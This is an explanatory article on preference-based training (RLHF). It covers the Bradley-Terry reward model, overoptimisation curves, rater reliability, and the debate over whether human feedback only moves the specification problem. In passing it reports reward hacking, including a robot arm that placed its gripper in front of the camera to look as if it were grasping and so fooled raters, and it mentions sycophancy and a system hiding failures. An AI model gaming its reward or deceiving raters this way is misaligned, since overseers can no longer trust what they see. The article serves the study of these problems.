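# How to specify good human feedback in preference-based training

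## How training on human preferences works

Preference-based training trains a machine-learning model on human judgements of which of its outputs are better. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model trained only to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two papers that introduced it independently in 2011, at first for agents acting in simple environments.

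### Why some tasks resist a hand-written reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, and that function can only use things a computer can measure. This is easy for a video game, because the game already keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard. For the egg, the function would have to calculate from a robot's sensor readings how well the egg was scrambled. A designer could reward a rough substitute, such as how little liquid remains in the pan, but the robot could also score well by tipping the pan onto the floor.

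This happens in practice and is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that exploited flaws in a physics simulation, collected intermediate rewards without finishing the task, or quit a game early to avoid losing points.

It is also hard to write a formula that measures the quality of text. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts overlaps in wording with a human-written summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with human judgments. In pairs of summaries from ordinary models, the one that human judges preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the paper's better models, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

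One alternative is to show the machine what to do, but this requires someone who can do the task, and people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by spending less than an hour answering 900 questions about which of two short clips looked better.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which set the pattern for chatbots. The researchers built it at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. The preference-based training then took four steps.

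1. Sample outputs. The current model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. Raters, the people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, say which answers are better. At OpenAI they ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking is a cheap source of pairs: nine answers yield 36 of them.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes that number up for answers that raters chose and down for answers that they rejected.
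4. Optimise the policy. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Only the second step needs people, which makes the method affordable. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy. The method worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues' raters, for example, preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

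### The Bradley-Terry model

A verdict is a choice and a reward is a number, so the third step needs a rule connecting them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap in points between two players to predict how often one beats the other.

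Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

and the developer minimises its average over all comparisons.

Suppose raters compare A with B many times and choose A in 75% of cases. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 75%. Setting the formula equal to 0.75 gives exp(r_A − r_B) = 3, so the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.56 with a gap of 1.1. It rises to 0.65 with a gap of 2.2, because the model is then overconfident and incurs a large loss on the quarter of verdicts that went to B. Only the gap affects the predictions, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues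 put it at the average score of their raters' own demonstrations. Developers don't gather a hundred verdicts on every pair, so the reward model has to estimate the odds by generalising from similar pairs.

The formula assumes, fairly crudely, that all raters judge on one shared scale. The 75% could come from raters who all find A slightly better but choose B by mistake a quarter of the time, or from a group in which three quarters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The fitted gap is 1.1 in both cases, so in the second the formula treats a minority's considered view as error. The formula also leaves out how strongly each rater prefers the winner. Some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how much better the winner was, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the developers reduced these answers to a plain win or loss before training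 on them.

The other assumption is that errors are random and that their rate falls toward zero as the gap between two outputs grows. Christiano and colleagues rejected the second part because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. With that correction, the same 75% implies a gap of about 1.25.

More data averages out random error in the labels, but not systematic error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added noise that flipped a third of their 300,000 labels, and the benefit of additional comparisons still followed the same curve, though a little less closely. If raters systematically favour long or confident answers, however, the formula has no term for that bias, so length or confidence is scored as quality. *B-Pref* (2021), a paper on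 benchmarks for this kind of training, uses the same formula and notes that leaving out raters' biases can lead to poor estimates of what they prefer.

### Why optimising too hard backfires

Even with ideal raters, the reward model only approximates their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then asked others which version was better. When the edit also shortened the summary, people chose the improved version 76% of the time. The reward model, which had learned to overrate length, scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time.

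A flaw like that does limited harm while the reward model only scores ordinary summaries. But optimisation searches for whatever raises the score, whether that is a better answer or one that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers the simplest case, where the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking high-scoring outputs then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, on average only half of the apparent gain is a real improvement in quality.

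In that simple case, true quality never falls. In experiments it does, so something beyond well-behaved noise must be causing the drop. One cause is that the comparisons cover only the outputs that earlier policies tended to produce, and an optimised policy moves away from those outputs. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

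Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the summaries got worse while their predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

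Human verdicts are too expensive for mapping that curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised against those, and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. When the policy simply writes n answers and submits the one with the highest score, the gold score follows

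R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the initial rate of gain and β the rate at which exploitation eats into it. (For reinforcement learning the last term is β log d.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team chose this form after looking at n up to 1,000, and it held when they went on to 60,000.

The usual precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used one for this reason. The penalty may help less than people hope. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it had about the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. Some newer methods drop the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they still have the problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024),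 Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning describes those methods well too.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore increase K only in proportion to log M. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. Their experiments clearly rule out gains proportional to M or to its square root, but barely distinguish their formula from a plain logarithm. The labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers leave a test on human preferences to later work.

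A larger limitation of these synthetic studies is that they treat the gold model as correct by definition. They measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels, so they cannot detect cases where the labels themselves were wrong.

### Reliability and validity

In the study of measurement, reliability is how consistently a judgement is repeated, by the same rater later or by different raters. Validity is how well the judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure.

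Suppose three raters compare two answers to a question about a drug dose, one fluent but wrong about the dose and the other clumsy but correct. None of the raters knows pharmacology or looks up the dose, and all three choose the fluent answer. They would make the same choice again next week, so their judgments are perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of accuracy. Averaging the judgments doesn't help, because all three raters made the same error. A reward model trained on many such judgments would correctly learn that these raters prefer fluent answers.

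Stiennon and colleagues recount that raters in an early project on summaries gave high marks to summaries the researchers considered fairly poor; the raters liked text copied straight from the article. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters agreed with the researchers, which was in 77% of comparisons. This agreement is evidence that the ratings were valid only if the researchers' judgement is the right standard. The researchers said they thought it was for short summaries, but that it probably would not be for tasks where people disagree about what good behaviour is.

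### What the algorithm leaves to people

The mathematics doesn't specify what raters should look for. Critics conclude that the difficulty of specifying the task has only moved from the reward function to the feedback process. Whether or not they are right, someone has to decide at least the following.

- What question to ask. Christiano and colleagues told raters of a simulated four-legged robot to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The robot then learned better than it did from verdicts computed from the task's true reward.
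- Which criteria count, and which wins when they conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training. For the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so they trained on one ordering and tested on another.
- Who the raters are. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it screened for their ability to spot harmful outputs and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues say plainly that the result reflects the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, and makes no claim to represent human values at large.
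- What raters know and how long they have. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and answered in three to five, which may have been too little to follow one of the games. OpenAI's raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add the rater's tiredness and the design of the interface to the things that shape a verdict.
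- What to do with disagreement and doubt. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and threw away every pair that a rater could not compare. Pooling all verdicts into one score is a decision as well, even when no one remembers taking it.

Metz and colleagues also suggest that there may be no true reward function for matters of taste, but the reward model will still produce a number.

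### Human comparisons in 2026

Lambert describes human raters, AI judges and programs as current sources of preference data. An AI judge is a language model that applies written criteria to outputs, and it can replace the human rater in the second step. In some domains a program can check the answer, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Cost is one reason for the shift away from human raters, since a small contract for human comparisons runs to about $500,000 over six weeks. Many teams new to the method skip human data altogether. Much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data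 and an account of how its makers collected it.

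## The objection that human feedback moves the specification problem

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal for a system so that pursuing it produces what the designers wanted. Preference-based training removes the need for one such statement, the hand-written reward function. Critics argue that the difficulty remains, because someone still has to say which human judgements are worth learning from.

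1. Raters' judgements define the reward, since the reward model learns whatever pattern the verdicts contain.
2. They define the reward that the developer wanted only if they are good judgements.
3. To call a judgement good, one needs a standard for what raters should prefer.
4. Someone has to write that standard down, and raters have to interpret it.
5. The developer therefore still has a specification problem, which now sits in the rater instructions.

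The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is shakier, because people apply plenty of standards that nobody has written down.

### The rater guide as a specification

Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors, which contain a good deal of specification. The general rule was to choose the clip "in which better things happen". That is vague, so each task had its own guide. For the simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was for one particular joint to move to the right. Moving left was worse than not moving, and the height of the joint broke ties. In a space shooting game, hitting an enemy was good and getting hit was "very bad". An agent that was already dead when the clip began counted as playing averagely, but a clip that showed it dying was definitely bad.

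Some of these rules express mathematics in plain English. In one task a robot arm has to keep a green dot close to a red one, and the guide ranks a clip that stays at an intermediate distance above one that is partly near and partly far. If one arm spends half its clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, and another stays at distance 1, the average distance is 1 in both clips, but the average squared distance is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The rule therefore has roughly the effect of penalising squared distance. Its writer made the kind of choice a reward designer makes, then left the contractors to apply it by eye.

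Contractors who judged video games first had to play each game for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. Playing gave them knowledge that the researchers didn't try to write into the guide.

A clear standard can also fail if raters can't tell whether it has been met. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved, and the robot earned its reward without grasping anything. The raters knew what grasping was, but they couldn't judge depth from the video. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

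### Three complaints that need different remedies

The objection combines three complaints. One is that nobody has stated the standard, which seems to have happened in the early summarisation project whose raters liked copied text. Clearer instructions help with this problem.

Another complaint is that raters know the standard but misapply it. Clearer instructions would not have helped the raters judge the robot hand, because they needed a better view. The same can happen with written answers, as in the drug dose example.

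The remaining objection is more theoretical and harder to answer. Even a complete record of raters' choices doesn't show which choices reflect what they want and which are mistakes. To learn what raters want, a developer has to assume something about how they err, and can't confirm that assumption from the record.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a person's reward function from their behaviour. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R scores what the person wants. The planner p turns wants into actions, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. Together they produce the policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

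p(R) = π

An observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, so watching for longer adds nothing. The observer must then split π into a planner p and a reward function R, but many such pairs produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 12.

Any reward function R is compatible with the policy π, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π will turn R into π.

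Armstrong and Mindermann's surprising result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually deal with having too many, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and by that measure three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be.

- The person wants nothing and acts out π by fixed habit.
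- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it with perfect rationality.
- The person wants the reverse, and at each moment makes the worst available choice by their own lights.

Each of these is only slightly longer than a description of π itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to reproduce π. A sensible account of a person is longer because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper proves the result about the absurd explanations, provided that length is measured in a reasonable programming language. Its claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

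We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If we flip the sign of the reward in the correct explanation and make the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by only a few symbols.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house that beats anything Bob could have except one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand the two goals are exact negatives, and the call fits both. An observer could watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out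 that learning about her this way already relies on many assumptions about people.

Some ambiguity about rewards, such as the position of the zero point, is harmless. Confusing goals with errors can be very harmful, because a system may end up optimising something close to the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They add that fairly minimal assumptions might be enough.

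Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on robots and games, reached a similar view in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" problem assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open.

Christiano also explains why the error model, which identifies which behaviour is a mistake, matters more as systems improve. Predicting an expert accurately is enough to match them, but a system that only does this will repeat the expert's mistakes. Any improvement on the expert has to come from the error model, so he calls it "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't be used to train this model because it doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. He allows an exception for narrow domains,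 where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Ratings differ from poker because a rater answers a question that the developer wrote, so the developer knows what the choice was meant to express. This advantage still depends on the rater having understood the question, tried to answer it, and been right more often than wrong. The Bradley-Terry model makes the last assumption for every pair. It always gives the higher score to the output that raters choose more often, so it learns the wrong answer to questions that most raters get wrong.

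### A worked example: the longer answer wins 80% of the time

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers in 80% of pairs, and the answers are otherwise evenly matched. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 80% into a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.4. Now let v be what the extra length is really worth to the raters, and let b be the pull of a habit of taking length as a sign of quality. If the two simply add up, then

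P(longer answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + b)))

The data fix the sum at 1.4 but leave the split open.

| What might be true of the raters | v | b | Predicted choice of longer answer | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value the extra detail | 1.4 | 0 | 80% | Write longer answers |
| They mistake length for quality | 0 | 1.4 | 80% | Ignore length |
| They would be better served by brevity, but length impresses them | −1.4 | 2.8 | 80% | Write shorter answers |

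A million more comparisons of the same kind would measure the 80% more precisely but would not rule out any of the three rows, so the choice between them has to come from outside the data. Standard training in effect chooses the top row, because its formula has no b. A developer who notices the pattern and subtracts 1.4 from the score of every longer answer chooses the middle row.

Other kinds of data can help. Suppose the developer gives some raters half an hour and a set of reference works, and they then choose the longer answer only 55% of the time. If the slower verdicts are free of the habit, v is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which leaves 1.2 for b. Most people would accept that inference, but it assumes that people judge better with more time. Someone could object that users also read quickly, so the quick verdict is the one that matters. Alternatively, the developer could pad answers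 with repetition and see whether raters choose the padded versions. If they do, it's fairly safe to call that a mistake, because hardly anyone wants repetition. This is also a normative assumption, but a very weak one.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues made an assumption of this sort in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modelled people as planners with limited foresight who plan a little, act, and then plan again. This model let their system infer goals from sequences of actions that were not optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because the system assumes a particular kind of planner.

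### Recognising good work without defining it

The strongest reply to the objection is that nobody has to write the standard down. People can tell cats from dogs in photographs without being able to define the difference, and machine learning models have learned to do so from labelled examples. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, expect that models can learn a user's intentions in the same way. They argue that some intentions may have no precise formal statement, in which case learning from examples is the only way to specify them.

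Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The reply depends on a different claim, that evaluating is easier than specifying. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again.

The backflip is more direct evidence on whether judging a behavior is easier than specifying it. OpenAI called it "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Writing a reward function for it took two hours, while the comparisons took less than an hour. The handwritten function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the robot's height, and small bonuses for joint effort and for moving backwards. None of those weights is obvious from the idea of a backflip. The robot trained on this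 function did flip, but OpenAI thought its flip was a lot less elegant than that of the robot trained on comparisons. This is only one task, and the people comparing the results had built the comparison method.

Raters can also improve on the standard they receive. In the racing game Enduro, the instructions said to pass as many cars as possible. An agent that explores at random rarely passes one, so it learns slowly from the game's score. Christiano and colleagues found that raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their verdicts did better than one trained on the score with a standard algorithm. The raters understood the purpose of the instruction and applied it to cases its wording didn't cover.

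Leike and colleagues hope that a learned reward can solve every problem of this type at once, "if we can provide the right data" and the reward model generalises correctly. In support, they argue that if any behaviour satisfies all the requirements, then some reward function favours it. An objector can grant this and still point out that the specification problem has become the problem of specifying the "right data". Leike and colleagues also set aside whose preferences the system should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. Their reply is therefore a good answer to the complaint that nobody has stated the standard, at least for a single user who knows good work on sight. It is much weaker when raters make systematic errors, because the model learns those too.

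### How well experts write reward functions

Human feedback can have specification problems and still be worth using if it does better than hand-written reward functions, which appear to be a poor alternative. In her 2025 talk *On Specification Data*, Serena Booth described evidence that experts are bad at writing reward functions even in a trivial setting. They tuned their functions to one particular learning algorithm, so the specification partly reflected the algorithm rather than the task. They also often wrote functions that failed to express what they intended.

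This weakens the objection's implied contrast between vague human feedback and a precise formula. A precise formula often specifies something other than what its designer wanted.

Booth also criticized preference learning, arguing that the usual way of learning a reward from non-experts rests on a mistaken assumption about how people express preferences, and that a different assumption fits them better, both in theory and in experiments. Her two findings concern different people doing different jobs, so they don't establish which method is better overall. But they suggest that a developer who uses preferences should put some effort into the formula that interprets them, as well as collecting more.

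Handwritten rewards keep a clear advantage over human feedback because they can use anything a sensor measures. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks normally penalise strong twisting forces in the joints, but the researchers removed those penalties because a person watching a video can't see such forces. If joint strain had mattered, the raters' judgments would have been a poor way to specify it.

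### The dispute over whether RLHF is progress

Researchers argued about much of this in a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. They call the issue outer alignment, the problem of finding a training objective that captures what the designers want.

The main sceptic said that RLHF could not be an advance on outer alignment, because it is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward button and doesn't specify when people should press it. Animal trainers have always worked this way. The sceptic added that people had used reinforcement learning for a decade to illustrate why outer alignment is hard, and cited an example by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a system learns the concept of happiness from a million pictures of people who are or aren't smiling. The pictures don't exclude a molecule-sized smiley face, so a powerful system might produce enormous numbers of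 them.

A defender replied that human feedback can be an advance without being different in principle. Optimising earlier reward functions, such as game scores or curiosity bonuses, would soon have produced unintended results, except in domains too simple for much to go wrong. Rewards from human feedback can be optimised further before this happens. The defender considered it an open question how much further, and whether that is anywhere near enough to automate most alignment research. The sceptic conceded that human feedback is probably better than a hard-coded reward but thought the overall dynamics were the same.

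Another participant said that RLHF had at least solved the backflip. The sceptic joked that by this measure every new capability solves an alignment problem, and connecting a model to a robot solves the alignment problem of folding towels. This argument is incomplete because a robot arm adds the ability to fold, whereas the backflip agent could already move and learned from human comparisons which movements people wanted.

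The two sides also disagreed about how carefully raters work. The sceptic had described them as crowd workers who think about each item for a few seconds. One of the developers of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, objected that its raters usually had a degree, worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand, and averaged ten minutes per comparison. The developer estimated that the difference between this process and the sceptic's description accounted for about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the citations that the model supplied to help raters. The sceptic apologised for writing seconds instead of minutes but did not change the conclusion.

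The sceptic and the WebGPT developer agreed on a lot. The developer accepted that the outer alignment of RLHF depends entirely on what people actually reward, and said that most of the difficulty in practice lies in getting them to reward the right thing, which is also the objection's conclusion. The sceptic therefore gave the method little credit, while the developer saw this difficulty as the work to be done. The claim that learned rewards withstand more optimisation could settle the matter, but nobody in the thread quantified it.

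### Feedback that stays open to correction

Abram Demski accepts that no standard will be right. His *Learning Normativity* argues that no type of feedback can be trusted perfectly, since people who label examples will get a few of them wrong, and that the training objective can't be defined perfectly at any level. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* connects this to outer alignment, because optimising hard for an imperfect objective amplifies its flaws. Demski therefore wants systems to treat feedback as uncertain and to reinterpret old feedback as they learn more about it.

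The verdicts of the raters who prefer longer answers are feedback about outputs, which is the first level. If an experienced rater remarks that people in a hurry overrate length, that is feedback about the verdicts, and a system of the kind Demski wants would use it to reinterpret all the verdicts it already had. Advice on how to spot such biases in general is feedback one level higher. There is no highest level, so nobody can give feedback at every level, and the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

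*Recursive Quantilizers II* sketches a design in which question-answering systems help to choose their own successors. One proposes a safe range of candidates, another proposes a way of scoring them, and a quantilizer draws the next system from the result. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better options from a trusted source instead of taking the highest-scoring one, which limits how far it can exploit a flaw in the score. People should be able to comment on how a system reaches its answers, including any part of it that can adapt. Demski says that his previous version failed because it had no way to reinterpret feedback and some of its parts could not be corrected. The proposal is a research target with no experimental results.

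A reviewer raised two doubts in the discussion of the sketch. The first was that people may be bad at giving abstract feedback, since they overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The second was that the full scheme may be unnecessary, because a crude formula for interpreting verdicts can still produce a model that interprets instructions more sensibly than the formula does, much as Stiennon and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model on a language model that already understood a good deal of English. Demski answered that the system only has to be able to use high-level feedback when someone offers it. He also expected any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail in a sufficiently capable system. The reviewer agreed about systems far beyond human ability, but preferred to watch for the point where a method stops working and repair it then. This plan depends on people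 noticing the failure in time, which is a large assumption when the system might have reasons to hide it.

Alex Turner would drop the demand for an accurate specification. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice of Turner's essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the strategy he opposes as capturing what people want very precisely in a training objective, training on it, and making it the system's only goal. Turner argues that every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, a developer can judge feedback by the behaviour it produces, without asking whether the reward model accurately represents human wishes, though someone would still have to tell good behaviour from bad.

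### Whether the regress ever stops

The objection seems to start an infinite regress. Judgements need a standard, the standard needs interpreting, and a good interpretation needs a further standard. Philosophers call such a regress vicious if nothing is settled until every step is complete, but many regresses are not vicious. For example, a dictionary defines every word using other words, yet people learn languages because they pick up some words without definitions.

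Rater instructions can also leave terms undefined. Nobody had to define "right" or "upright" for the contractors who judged robots. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. A developer who can't write these assumptions down can still hire people who have them.

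The same paper lists several limits to this sharing. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say they value. Where raters differ like this, more interpretation only produces more disagreement, and someone has to decide whose interpretation to use.

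So the regress stops early and is harmless when people share the standard and can see whether an output meets it. It becomes serious when they don't share the standard, or when nobody can separate the raters' mistakes from their wishes and the policy is optimised hard enough for the difference to matter. Christiano draws a similar contrast between driving a car and designing a city.

### When moving the problem counts as progress

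Moving a problem often helps solve it, provided the move makes the problem easier. Several things would show that preference-based training does this for the specification problem.

The most direct evidence would be a better result from human feedback than from a hand-written reward for the same effort, on a measure that neither the raters nor the reward designer used. The backflip experiment comes close, since the feedback took under an hour and the reward function took two, but it has no independent measure. A fair test would give expert reward designers and raters equal time on the same tasks, and have other people judge the trained systems without knowing which method produced them.

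The LessWrong defender's claim could be tested too. One could optimise against a handwritten reward and a learned one for the same task, plot true quality as Gao and colleagues did, and see which curve peaks later and higher. If the learned reward's curve did, that would count as progress, even if both curves eventually fell. A developer who planned to optimise past that peak would still need a better reward or have to stop early.

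Mistakes should also become easier to find and repair. The robot hand example partly supports human feedback on this point. Anyone who knew what grasping was could see the fault once the view was good enough, and drawing a few lines in the scene fixed it, without anyone having to work out a new formula. Mistakes that all the raters share are harder to find, so the developer needs people with more knowledge or more time than the raters to review a sample of the verdicts.

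Using human feedback can make the specification harder to inspect and criticise. OpenAI's handwritten reward for the backflip is a few lines of code, so a reader can see exactly what it rewards and dispute the weight given to each term. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgments can't be read this way, and if the developer publishes neither the rater instructions nor the comparisons, people outside the company have no statement of the standard to criticise.

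## Choosing the criteria and writing the rater instructions

Rater instructions tell raters what to judge, how to weigh one quality against another and how to record a verdict. Developers usually keep them private, but OpenAI released part of the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters, which Lambert's *Preference Data* cites as a popular example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the much looser approach taken that same year by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The best evidence of current practice is a leak reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media. The article describes guides that OpenAI gives to contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies.

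### Deciding whose interest the judgement serves

Raters can't say which answer is better until someone tells them whether to judge by what the user wants now, what helps the user later, or how the answer affects other people. For example, suppose a student asks for an essay to hand in tomorrow. A finished essay would please the student tonight, but it wouldn't help them prepare for the exam and would be unfair to classmates who wrote their own.

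OpenAI's InstructGPT guide covers all of these, but unevenly. It accounts for third parties by defining harm to include damage to other people, property, the environment and institutions. It gives less attention to the user's later interest, though raters were supposed to mark down bad real-world advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was helping them with the task. This test considers only the person making the request. Someone who asks for fifty fake restaurant reviews, for example, would prefer an answer that provides them. Raters should already have marked that answer down under the harm criterion, but if they find the case borderline, the test favors the answer with the fake reviews.

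Anthropic used separate tasks for helpfulness and harmfulness, so no rater had to weigh the user's interests against those of people the user might harm. In one task, raters asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

Developers who collect helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately must still decide how to weigh them. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other, so the helpfulness model tended to prefer the replies that raters had marked as more harmful. Training on a mixture of both fixed this. The trade-off between users and third parties therefore depended partly on the proportions of the mixture, although larger models were much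 less sensitive to them. A developer who splits the tasks should justify those proportions as carefully as a written priority rule.

The split also made conversations that probed for harm get steadily worse, because raters always picked the worse reply. Bai and colleagues concede that such data is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

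### Choosing criteria that raters can apply

Many projects never define what they want. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. Researchers who aimed for "high-quality" text often said little about why quality mattered or whether people agreed on what it was. "Preference" meant practical usefulness in some papers, stylistic taste in others and principles of behaviour in others still. Kirk and colleagues call terms such as helpful, honest and harmless "empty signifiers", words that everyone approves of but interprets differently.

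Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. They recommend breaking a broad quality into narrower ones, such as accurate, complete and clearly written. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT by listing what each term covered. Under "helpful", it listed using clear language, not rambling, and addressing the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it poorly.

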